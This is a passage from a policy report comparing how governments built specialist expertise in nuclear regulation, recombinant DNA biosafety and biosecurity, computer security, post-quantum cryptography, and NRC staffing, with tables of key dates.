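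The date on which Japan's capacity matched its workload is the most debatable entry. The NRA absorbed JNES in 2014, which gave it enough experts for reactors to begin restarting the next year, but utilities had applied for ten reviews on one day in July 2013. Some reviews have taken more than a decade, partly because the companies struggled to prove that their sites were safe from earthquakes.

| | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
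|---|---|---|
| First documented recognition | By the mid-1990s, when Japan joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety | April 2008, in the government's nuclear policy |
| First specialist post or body | January 2001 for NISA and 2003 for JNES, although ministries had licensed reactors for decades | September 2009, FANR |
| Capacity matches workload | Not before the accident; afterwards about 2014 for review, with long delays, and about 2020 for inspection | By July 2012 for the construction licence and February 2020 for operation, in both cases with foreign staff |
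| Trigger | TEPCO's falsified records for JNES; the accident of March 2011 for the NRA | The government's own plan to build reactors |
| Later decline | Under way by 2026 in the recruitment of experienced staff, with many retirements due within ten years | None evident by early 2026 |

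## Safety and security expertise in genetic engineering

The nuclear regulators described so far worked mainly to prevent accidents. Research on dangerous organisms needs two kinds of specialist, because it can cause accidents and also produces materials and methods that someone could use to harm people on purpose. Biosafety specialists keep organisms from infecting laboratory workers or escaping. Biosecurity specialists try to keep people from stealing organisms or turning research into weapons. Biologists organised safety review within about three years of learning to move genes between species in the early 1970s, but the US government took nearly thirty years to set up a board to advise it on misuse.

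### Containment at Fort Detrick

The safety methods came largely from the US Army's biological weapons programme, which ran at Camp Detrick (later Fort Detrick) in Maryland from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in 1969. Staff there grew dangerous bacteria in vessels of up to 10,000 litres and had to learn how to avoid catching the diseases.

By 1955 Detrick's safety division, under Arnold Wedum, had 25 to 30 people. In *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, Barbeito and Kruse call it the largest biological safety organisation ever assembled, though both men worked there and are not neutral. After a dropped glass dish infected five people with tularemia, a bacterial disease, the safety staff re-enacted the accident with twenty dishes of a stand-in bacterium and recovered the bacterium from the air 70 feet away. Plastic dishes released less, so Detrick switched to plastic.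 The staff also helped to design sealed cabinets that filtered and incinerated the outgoing air.

In April 1955 fourteen people from the Army's three biological warfare laboratories met at Detrick for the first biological safety conference. Attendance required a secret clearance, but unclassified sessions began in 1957. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, first sent people in 1964, as did the agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Civilian agencies therefore had access to Detrick's methods about ten years before they needed them for genetic engineering. The National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, was already applying similar methods to tumour viruses and started a safety training programme in 1972.

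Most molecular biologists knew little about biosafety. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) quotes the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg on newcomers who sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth and poured cultures down the sink. Natural organisms were already infecting laboratory workers. According to the second part of Kruse and Barbeito's history, Robert Pike told the biosafety conference in 1975 about 3,921 laboratory infections, of which 164 were fatal and only 18 percent came from known accidents.

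### A voluntary pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. In 1972 Berg's laboratory joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, to DNA from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Berg planned to put this DNA into *E. coli*, but the scientist Robert Pollack telephoned to object that this would put cancer genes into an organism that lives in people. Berg consulted colleagues and stopped the experiment.

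In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a scientific conference about a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy formed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria a resistance gene that their species did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The letter also urged caution about joining animal DNA to plasmids.

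Nobody could enforce the pause, but Grace found that everyone observed it, including scientists who thought it unnecessary. It must have helped that the field was small and that many of the signatories were leading molecular biologists. The pause delayed the need for safety expertise and so gave the field time to build it, much as a nuclear regulator can by withholding a permit.

In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material* credits the idea of grading experiments by risk to the biologist Sydney Brenner, who had already recommended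 it to a British inquiry, the Ashby working party.

### The guidelines of 1976

An NIH advisory committee held its first meeting immediately after Asilomar and reviewed the country's containment facilities that May. It took a year and a half to produce detailed guidelines, according to Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers. NIH released the guidelines on 23 June 1976 and applied them from that day to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976).

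The guidelines used two scales. The first graded the laboratory:

| Level | Physical containment |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with good microbiological practice |
| P2 | Restricted access, with cabinets for work that throws a lot of droplets into the air |
| P3 | Controlled entry, inward airflow and much wider use of cabinets |
| P4 | Sealed cabinets or protective suits, airlocks, showers and sterilised waste |

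The second scale graded the bacterium that carried the new DNA. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. An EK2 strain had to be so weak that no more than one in 100 million cells could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness researchers had also confirmed in animals and people.

Inserting mouse DNA generally required P3 and EK2. Most primate DNA, which was more likely to carry viruses that infect people, required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. A weaker bacterium could thus partly replace stricter laboratory containment. The guidelines banned some experiments, including those that used genes for powerful toxins.

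The researcher first assessed the hazard and proposed the containment. A local biohazards committee then certified to NIH that the facilities, procedures and training were adequate. The scientists who reviewed the grant application also assessed the risk themselves. NIH's advisory committee interpreted the rules and considered new kinds of experiment.

The local committees were mostly part-time groups of the institution's own scientists. The 1976 guidelines recommended that they include people who understood recombinant DNA, biological safety and engineering. A 1978 revision required at least five members, at least two of them from outside the institution, and a biological safety officer wherever researchers worked at P3 or P4.

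Universities could recruit for such posts from the field that Detrick had started, but many had a lot to catch up on. At Yale, individual investigators looked after safety themselves until 1970, and the university opened a biological safety department only in 1978, according to a later part of ABSA's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*. At the University of North Carolina, a survey reported in 1977 found 28 safety cabinets, of which only three had been tested since they were installed five years earlier. Filters leaked in most of them, so a committee could evidently approve a laboratory whose equipment did not work.

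The most dangerous recombinant DNA research, done at P4 containment, relied directly on Detrick. In January 1977 engineers began converting one of its old laboratories, which had sealed cabinets from 1954, for this work.

NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withholding money. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded, but the guidelines never became law. Companies followed them voluntarily. Some cities went further. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, a board of mostly non-scientists met twice a week through the autumn of 1976, and the city then required regular inspections. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* cites such boards as evidence that self-policing by experts is never enough. Cambridge added an outside check that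 NIH had not required, but it is hard to show that this made the research safer, because the feared organisms did not appear anywhere.

Berg told Grace that nobody could cite a harmful incident caused by recombinant DNA methods. NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience accumulated. Its *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) sets out a proposal to abolish the advisory committee, but the committee survived with a smaller role. The specialists had overestimated the hazard, but it was still useful that they had taught many biochemists to handle microorganisms properly.

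### How far ahead were they acting?

Katja Grace wrote her study of Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that people sometimes cite Asilomar as an example of scientists acting before a danger arrived, and that Grace wanted to check whether this was true. She asked, among other things, whether the scientists had prepared for any risk at least fifteen years away.

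She found no good evidence that they had. David Baltimore, another organiser, told her that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years off, because they had enough to do with what was already possible. Every category of precaution in the conference statement covered at least some experiments that scientists could already do. Nobody seems to have foreseen the technique either, and Baltimore said it had completely surprised him. (For action that did come years ahead, AI Impacts points to the physicist Leo Szilard, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in secret in the 1930s.)

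The biologists deserve credit mainly for reacting fast. They asked for a study within days of hearing about Boyer's method, and they built a review system without waiting for an accident. An institution that reacts this quickly doesn't need to forecast far ahead if it can borrow specialists and pause the work in the meantime.

Grace also asked how much feedback they had on whether their precautions were working, so that they could adjust them. She thought they had little, since an organism that has spread is hard to remove, and she found no strong example of a measurement that could serve as an early signal. Detrick's experiments seem to me a partial exception, because staff there could, without infecting anyone, count the bacteria that escaped from a cabinet or a broken dish. Such tests show whether containment works, but not whether an organism is dangerous enough to need it.

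Even this feedback could come very late. The biologist George Church told Grace that his group had retested an old method of weakening *E. coli*, which was supposed to make the bacteria die outside the laboratory for lack of a nutrient. The bacteria survived on the contents of broken wild *E. coli*, so reviewers had been relying on a weaker barrier than they thought.

### What Asilomar left out

At the opening session, Baltimore ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and the use of the new methods in weapons. The working group on plasmids nevertheless wrote that military applications were perhaps the greatest potential hazard of altered microorganisms, and called for a treaty to ban such applications. After the conference, Baltimore asked the US arms control agency whether the new Biological Weapons Convention already banned them.

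Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, argued that the participants had defined the problem to suit themselves, assessing the hazards of experiments they wanted to do and neglecting commercial uses and misuse. Other critics noted that the organisers had invited few experts in public health or the environment, and Boyer thought the attempt to avoid government regulation looked self-serving. Some of the scientists' own remarks support the critics. Berg, Singer and James Watson noticed that people considered their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

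Berg replied that a short meeting had to deal with the most urgent question, whether planned experiments would make people ill. The organisers also thought they had no control over germ warfare and were not especially qualified to judge it. Berg and Baltimore both believe the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They could add that self-interested scientists would have been unlikely to stop their own experiments.

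This is a good defence of the agenda for one meeting, but a much less convincing reason for what happened afterwards. Berg later wrote that the organisers expected others to deal with the remaining issues as they became "imminent and estimable", but no civilian institution was responsible for noticing when they did. The NIH committee took up Asilomar's question about accidents and hired or borrowed people who could answer it.

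Misuse was also less remote than the organisers thought. The Soviet Union was expanding a secret weapons programme in the mid-1970s and later used genetic engineering in it. Berg recalled that people often suspected this at the time. American microbiologists also knew about such work in their own country. Leading civilian microbiologists had organised the Detrick programme's wartime research and kept close ties with the military during the Cold War, according to Vogel's dissertation on the programme. Knowledge of biological weapons therefore existed, but the military held it and much of it was secret.

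### Mousepox, anthrax and the Fink report

In early 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus so deadly that it killed naturally resistant mice and even some vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. Church told Grace that the researchers had expected a milder virus, and that the result "makes perfect sense with hindsight." Biosafety reviewers could ask whether such a virus might escape, but they had no duty to ask whether the published result might help someone make a weapon.

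That autumn someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at Fort Detrick, who killed himself in 2008 before he could stand trial. A scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider who had every reason to know the safety procedures, but those procedures are designed to protect people who want to follow them.

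The anthrax was also a natural organism. Baltimore told Grace that worry about engineered weapons had probably drawn attention away from natural ones, which he still considers more useful to an attacker. In 2002 Congress required laboratories to register their stocks of the most dangerous organisms, and required the government to check the background of everyone with access to them. These rules help to secure stored organisms, but the mousepox paper had raised the different problem of how to judge an experiment whose results might themselves be dangerous.

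In October 2003, a committee of the US national academies chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that needed review for possible misuse, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a disease easier to spread. It recommended that the local biosafety committees do the first review and that a national board advise them.

Using the existing committees was a sensible way to save time. But someone who can tell whether a virus will leak from a cabinet may not know how a terrorist would use a scientific paper. Judging that risk also requires knowledge of weapons and intelligence, and it offers less feedback than biosafety, where an officer can test a filter. Years without an attack may mean that review is working or that nobody has tried.

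### The bird flu dispute

The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004, with up to 25 part-time voting members. In 2007 the board proposed a national system for reviewing dual-use research, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The government did not adopt a policy of this kind until March 2012, when the board was already in the middle of its hardest case.

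Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. NIH had funded both projects. The board saw the papers only after the teams had done the experiments and submitted the results for publication.

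In December 2011 the board asked the journals to leave out the details. Many flu researchers objected that health agencies needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government also had no workable way to send them only to people who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the two papers and supported publishing both in full, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Whichever decision was right, the board should have been able to advise before the work began, when it could still have suggested a safer experiment.

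The March 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded, and a second policy in 2014 required universities to set up review committees of at least five people. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of lab leaks* traces the federal funding pause of 2014 to 2017 back to the H5N1 dispute, but the more immediate trigger was several accidents at government laboratories in 2014, including one in which CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax. When the pause ended, the health department set up a panel to review proposals that might create a potential pandemic virus. By early 2023 it had reviewed only three projects. That may be because few proposals were dangerous, or because the funding agencies, which the panel relied on to refer cases, missed some.

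### The 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House combined these rules into one broader policy and gave universities a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also told them to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", certain work that could make a pathogen more harmful, until a new policy was ready.

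The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement policy, so universities spent that autumn under the one the president had told officials to replace. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity policy on the National Security Council staff, had resigned in July. NIH meanwhile suspended dozens of projects.

The order called for stricter enforcement, including a ban of up to five years on federal life-science grants for violators. But stricter rules do not provide reviewers who can tell a dangerous proposal from an ordinary one. Much of the reviewing still falls to university committees whose members have other jobs, and there seems to be no public count of the full-time federal staff who review research for misuse. A replacement policy with a wider definition would give both groups more research to review.

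### The five dates

The entry for when security capacity matched the workload is the least certain, because nobody knows how many proposals the reviewers should have caught.

| | Safety of recombinant DNA | Security against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| First documented recognition | 1973, in the letter from conference participants to the National Academy of Sciences | February 1975 for the danger, by Asilomar's plasmid group; October 2003 for civilian review expertise, by the Fink committee |
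| First specialist post or body | February 1975, the NIH advisory committee, which drew on Detrick's much older expertise | 2004, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity |
| Capacity matches workload | Roughly 1976 to 1978, with uneven local staffing and equipment | Not clearly reached by late 2025 |
| Trigger | Boyer's method of 1973, with no accident | The mousepox paper and anthrax letters of 2001; later the H5N1 dispute and the accidents of 2014 |
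| Later decline | A smaller role for the NIH committee from the late 1990s, after the hazard proved smaller than feared | Disruption from May 2025, when the president ordered a new policy before one was ready |

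## Computer security expertise and preparation for quantum computers

Biologists set up safety review decades before anyone took responsibility for preventing misuse. Computer security specialists planned for deliberate attackers from the start, but the US government still had too few of these specialists half a century after its advisers said it would need them. Cryptographers, who work in the same field, prepared much better for quantum computers. They published replacements for vulnerable codes before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break the old ones.

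### Ware and Anderson on shared computers

Early computers ran one job at a time, so the military could protect secret data by guarding the room and clearing the machine between jobs. In the 1960s computers began to serve many people at once, often at distant terminals. Only the operating system, the program that controls all the others, kept users from reading one another's data.

Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, described the danger at a computing conference in April 1967. *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) listed wiretaps, dishonest maintenance engineers and users who secretly rewrote the software. Ware thought some authority would have to certify that a system's controlling program was sound. A military security officer might have to "take the word of computer experts or become a computer expert himself", and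 a private company had no such officer.

Ware then chaired a task force for the Defense Department. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (February 1970), described the specialists in some detail. A system certifier would decide how secret the data on a given machine could be. A system security officer would check users' clearances and monitor the machine day to day, and an independent group would keep probing it for weaknesses. The task force doubted that one person could fill several technical posts, because the skills were too different. It also told the department that it immediately needed a body to certify systems, and that such a body would be "difficult to create on short notice".

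The department classified the Defense Science Board report as confidential, although any well-stocked technical library held the same information. RAND reissued it without the classification in October 1979.

James Anderson, a consultant who had served on the task force, led a study for the Air Force in 1972. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports that the 1970 report had not had the intended impact and that "virtually nothing" then under way would solve the Air Force's problem. According to the companion *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), one reason was that the task force had found the problem so poorly understood that it recommended less research than its sponsors had expected.

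Anderson had strong evidence that the danger was real. The government had hired "tiger teams" to break into its computers, and every known team had succeeded. After one break-in, the owner and manufacturer of a large system spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to it. The next team broke in with less than one person-week of work.

His plan would have cost nearly $30 million over six financial years. He estimated that insecure computers were already costing the Air Force about $100 million a year, mainly because it kept separate machines for secret and ordinary work. That estimate is rough because it relies on the panel's guess that insecurity raised costs by 40 percent. The plan would have funded research, prototypes and a designers' handbook, but its cost tables had no line for training people.

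### Slow progress, then the Morris worm

In *Security and Privacy in the 80s*, Ware (1980) recalled that progress was very slow into the 1970s, except at a few defence installations. Companies began to worry after fires, a few bombings and several cases of sprinklers soaking computers. These events had little to do with the attacks he had described, and a company could respond to them without hiring anyone who understood operating systems.

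The Air Force and other defence agencies funded research on Anderson's main idea, a small core of the operating system that experts could check completely, but the Air Force ended its largest such project in 1976. The Defense Department opened a centre to evaluate the security of commercial computers in January 1981, almost eleven years after the task force called the need immediate.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a "worm", a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the Internet. It used flaws in two common programs for the Unix operating system and guessed passwords. It did no permanent damage, but it slowed or stopped machines at most of the country's big research centres. Press reports put the number infected at 6,000. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's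 auditors, that number came from taking an estimate that 10 percent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected and applying it to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

University researchers did most of the work of stopping the worm. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) credits an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not government staff. Researchers at Berkeley analyzed the worm with the help of Unix experts who happened to be in town for a workshop. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had no Unix expert on site and struggled to decide which of several conflicting fixes to trust. Many system operators elsewhere could not tell that they were under attack.

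In mid-November the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had created the Internet's first network, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. The team had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call. The agency could act this fast because the specialists already existed and only needed coordination.

CERT could do little about the people who managed the computers. GAO found that many were researchers who looked after the machines part time and did not worry much about security. In October 1988 Berkeley had sent out a fix for a flaw in another program. Mitre, a defence research organisation, installed it on many of its computers but missed one, and intruders got in through that machine.

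In the Defense Department's favour, Ware's task force had written mainly about classified computers, which the worm did not reach because the department kept them on separate networks. The task force had not asked for an emergency team either. But it had written that the problem would spread beyond the department and that other agencies and industry should see its report, which they could hardly do while it was classified.

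### The US government's record since 1997

By 2000, the responsible institutions had clearly seen the need for better computer security. Congress's auditors at GAO added information security to their list of high-risk government activities in 1997, and it was still on the list in 2025. When the ILOVEYOU virus spread by email in 2000, GAO's *Information Security* called for improvements both within agencies and across the government.

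The CyberCorps scholarship, the government's main attempt to train its own recruits, began in 2001. It pays for up to three years of a student's degree, and the graduate then works in government for as long as the scholarship lasted. By the mid-2020s it had produced roughly 5,000 graduates, or about 200 a year. In September 2025 the auditors reported that 23 civilian agencies employed at least 63,934 people in cybersecurity and related work. Even if every graduate had stayed in government, they would have made up only about 8 percent of that workforce. The auditors also considered the agencies' figures incomplete and unreliable, so the government did not know how many specialists it had or how many more it needed.

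The US government then began to lose computer security staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian agencies and essential services, had about 3,400 staff in January 2025 and about 2,400 a year later. The administration argued that the agency had strayed from its main job. The totals do not show how many of those who left were technical specialists, but a general hiring freeze also kept out new specialists for most of 2025. Some CyberCorps graduates could not find the government jobs that their scholarships required, and under the programme's rules the scholarship becomes a loan if they do not find one within 18 months. Meanwhile, AI systems were rapidly getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

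In December 2025 the government announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists, including security specialists, who would mostly serve for two years. Officials at Japan's old nuclear regulator used to stay about as long. Terms that short create the same problem in any job that takes years to learn, because people leave before they have learned it.

### How to read the "workforce gap"

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. In 2024 it put the worldwide gap at 4.8 million people, compared with a workforce of 5.5 million. It surveys people who work in security and calculates, in essence,

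gap = staff that organisations say they need − staff available.

Suppose a company employs eight security specialists, and their manager tells ISC2 in its survey that the company needs twelve. ISC2 would count a gap of four, even if the company has money for only one more. It uses estimates of the number of organisations to scale such answers up to whole countries, much as someone scaled up MIT's 10 percent in 1988. ISC2 says that the gap is not a count of vacancies.

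The method probably overstates the shortage. Security managers usually want more staff, and they do not have to choose in the survey between another analyst and something else the company needs. ISC2 also sells the qualifications that new specialists would take. Between 2023 and 2024 its estimate of the gap grew by 19 percent while the workforce hardly grew, and respondents most often blamed a lack of budget for the shortage. The following year ISC2 stopped publishing the estimate, explaining that respondents cared more about missing skills than about staff numbers.

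CyberSeek, a US project, counts job advertisements instead, and found about half a million over twelve months in 2024 and 2025. An advertisement usually means that the employer has some money to hire someone. But the count includes jobs where security is only one of several duties, and vacancies left by people who moved to other security jobs.

Employers may still be short of people who can analyze a new piece of malicious software, even if the totals are inflated. But the government had paid to train the CyberCorps graduates who could not find posts, so for them, at least, the obstacle was a lack of funded jobs.

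### What a quantum computer would break

When a web browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key while others may be listening. They use public-key cryptography, which depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In the RSA system, for example, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. The product typically has 617 digits, and no known method would let ordinary computers recover the primes in a reasonable time.

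In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. His method turns the problem into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Halfway through the pattern, the remainder is 4. Subtracting 1 gives 3 and adding 1 gives 5, which are the factors of 15. Larger numbers need an extra step and sometimes a second try, but the principle is the same.

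For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process a combination of many powers at once and make them interfere, so a measurement will probably reveal the pattern's length. A similar method breaks the other public-key systems in common use. Ciphers that use a key both sides already share are much safer, and longer keys are enough to protect most of them.

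Shor did not prove that anyone could build such a machine. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a quantum computer with just under a million error-prone quantum bits could factor a 617-digit RSA number in less than a week, down from the 20 million quantum bits he and Martin Ekerå had estimated in 2019. The machines of 2025 were still far too small.

The threat begins before the machine exists, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca put this as a rule: an organisation is in trouble if

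years the data must stay secret + years needed to change systems > years until the machine arrives.

Suppose a quantum computer that can break current encryption arrives in 2040. An organisation that must keep its data secret for ten years and needs eight years to change its encryption should have started by 2022. Deciding when to start training reactor reviewers requires the same kind of backward calculation.

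### From Shor's proof to a standard

Cryptographers could build on earlier work. Robert McEliece had proposed an encryption system based on error-correcting codes in 1978, and nobody has found a fast quantum attack on it. Researchers held the first conference on quantum-resistant methods, now known as post-quantum cryptography, in Belgium in May 2006. In August 2015 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that it planned to move to these methods.

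The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for proposals in December 2016. It received 82 by the deadline a year later, and 69 met its requirements. It then published the designs and invited anyone to attack them. In 2022, Ward Beullens broke one of the finalists, Rainbow, with an attack that took a weekend on a laptop. That summer, two other researchers broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither attack used a quantum computer. If NIST had chosen a design in 2017 without this testing, it might well have chosen a weak one.

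NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. In March 2025 it chose a backup method, based on different mathematics, in case someone breaks the main one for exchanging keys.

### Why this need was met early

Shor's proof helped, because it showed cryptographers exactly which systems would fail. But convincing evidence was not enough in the 1970s, when Anderson could point to tiger teams that had broken into real computers. NIST, by contrast, was preparing for a machine that did not exist.

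NIST's position mattered more, because Congress had made it responsible for the security standards of unclassified government computers in 1987, and it had run a similar public competition for an ordinary cipher between 1997 and 2000. By contrast, the Defense Department in 1970 had not yet decided who would certify computers, and it took more than ten years to set up a centre. Cryptography was also an established profession with university departments and journals, and cryptographers routinely attacked one another's designs. NIST needed only a small team because outside experts did much of the work.

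The most important difference was probably that the work on quantum-resistant cryptography produced a standard, a document that a few hundred experts can finish and everyone can then use. Keeping computers secure takes skilled people in every organisation, year after year, and no agency can do it for the others. The success with quantum-resistant cryptography is therefore weak evidence that governments can train and keep a large workforce in time.

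### Standards are not deployment

Quantum-resistant standards protect only the systems that use them, and adoption has been very uneven. By late 2025, more than half of the human-generated web traffic through Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's traffic, used quantum-resistant key exchange. The few companies that control most browsers and large web services could make this change through routine updates. The move to quantum-resistant digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, has been much slower. Many bank terminals, industrial controllers and satellites will be even harder to change.

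The US government aims to remove most of the risk by 2035. In 2024 the White House estimated that this would cost civilian agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years. The NSA's rules for national security systems are stricter and require most new equipment to support quantum-resistant methods from January 2027.

Each organisation must first find where it uses the old cryptography, which is often buried in products it bought. This takes engineers who know the organisation's systems, and in the US government they come from the workforce that shrank in 2025. Like Mitre in 1988, an agency could replace the old cryptography on most of its computers and still miss one. If a large quantum computer is decades away, there is time to find the rest, but the change may already be late for secrets that must be kept that long.

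### The five dates

For quantum-resistant cryptography, the date on which capacity matched the workload depends on whether the work is writing standards or installing them.

| | Computer security | Quantum-resistant cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| First documented recognition | April 1967 for the problem, by Ware; February 1970 for particular specialists, by the Defense Department's task force | 1994 for the threat, by Shor; August 2015 for the change to new methods, by the NSA |
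| First specialist post or body | January 1981 for evaluating computers; November 1988 for emergencies, CERT | NIST's existing cryptographers, with a public competition from December 2016 |
| Capacity matches workload | Not clearly reached | August 2024 for standards; not yet for deployment |
| Trigger | The Morris worm for CERT | Shor's proof and progress in building quantum computers, with no known attack |
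| Later decline | 2025, with large staff losses at the main civilian agency | None evident in the standards by 2025, though NIST lost some senior security staff that year |

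## Expertise built for a demand that did not arrive

NIST could prepare for quantum computers with a small team because outside experts did much of the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not rely on outsiders in this way when it expected many new reactors in the mid-2000s. It hired hundreds of permanent staff, but most of the reactors were never built, and the agency shrank over the next decade. By 2025 Congress and the president wanted it to license many new reactors quickly.

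### Letters of intent

As of 2006, nobody had applied to build an American power reactor since the Three Mile Island accident. But interest had revived because natural gas was getting more expensive and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 offered new plants tax credits, loan guarantees and insurance against regulatory delays (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Companies began telling the NRC by letter that they intended to apply, and the agency based its forecast largely on these letters.

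GAO's *Human Capital* (2007) gives the January 2007 forecast of at least 20 applications for 29 reactors, with the first due that October. The NRC planned to grow from about 3,100 employees to nearly 4,000 by 2010. About a third of its staff with critical skills would be eligible to retire by then, so it had to hire 300 to 400 people a year.

GAO, Congress's auditor, listed the size of the future workload as a key uncertainty, but it warned of a staff shortage, which it thought might eventually limit the country's electricity supply. In September, GAO's *Nuclear Energy* (2007) still considered it uncertain whether the NRC could manage the surge, although the agency had opened an Office of New Reactors and hired a significant number of people. Applications had overwhelmed the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, so there was good reason to hire early.

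The staff figures below exclude the inspector general's office. They come from the NRC's *Achieving Exemplary Nuclear Regulation in the 21st Century* (2015) and its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (April 2026), which also gives the budgets from 2025 on. Earlier budgets come from GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017), the NRC's revised tables for its 2016 request, and Exchange Monitor's *NRC Requests Small Budget Plus-Up* (2020).

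| Financial year | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3,095 | $669 million |
| 2008 | 3,667 | – |
| 2010 | 3,976 | $1.07 billion |
| 2015 | 3,677 (projected) | $1.02 billion |
| 2020 | – | $856 million |
| 2025 | 2,759 | $944 million |
| 2026 | 2,734 (budgeted) | $971 million |
| 2027 | 2,543 (requested) | $892 million (requested) |

New reactors explain only part of the growth. The NRC's budget history lists increases of 860 posts between 2006 and 2010, of which only the 430 added in 2007 and 2008 were meant mainly for new reactors. Many of the rest went to inspections, licence renewals for existing plants and a proposed waste repository.

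### Eighteen applications and two reactors

The forecast of applications was nearly right. The NRC says it received 18 applications for 28 large reactors. Companies then asked it to suspend or cancel 10 of the reviews, and the other eight led to licences for 14 reactors. Only two of the 14 have entered service, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. The owners of two more, in South Carolina, abandoned them half built in 2017.

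The NRC predicted quite well how many companies would apply but badly overestimated how many would go on to build. A letter of intent costs a company very little. An application did not commit a company to build either, and the rules for the 2005 tax credits favoured companies that applied by the end of 2008, which gave them a reason to apply before deciding whether to build. By 2011 interest was already fading, largely because natural gas had become cheap and plentiful. The Fukushima accident that March weakened it further.

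Some of the extra staff proved useful after Fukushima, when the NRC had to require safety improvements at every American plant. Instead of asking for more people, the agency moved staff over, particularly from its work on new reactors. It had not hired them for this, but an agency without spare staff would have had to find people elsewhere.

### Shrinking past the target

In June 2014 the NRC started Project Aim 2020, a programme to fit the agency to its smaller workload. The project team found that some offices had unfilled funded posts while others had people in posts with no funding. The agency had no working system for tracking skills, so supervisors looking for an expert relied on past experience and "the grapevine". The team proposed an NRC about 10 percent smaller by 2020, with 3,400 posts and a budget of $900 million.

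The companies the NRC regulates had a strong interest in these cuts. The law required the agency to recover about 90 percent of its budget from fees, so the owners of existing plants were helping to pay for a workforce that had grown to license new ones.

By 2017 the NRC had 587 fewer posts than at its 2011 peak, according to GAO's *Strategic Human Capital Management* (2017). GAO criticised the agency for setting no goals for the size and skills of its workforce beyond the two-year budget cycle. The auditors feared that the agency would not have enough time to develop the people it needed for later work, Government Executive (2017) reported. The NRC accepted GAO's advice and now forecasts its workload five years ahead. But it kept shrinking well past the Project Aim target and had 2,957 employees by July 2024.

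### Demand returns

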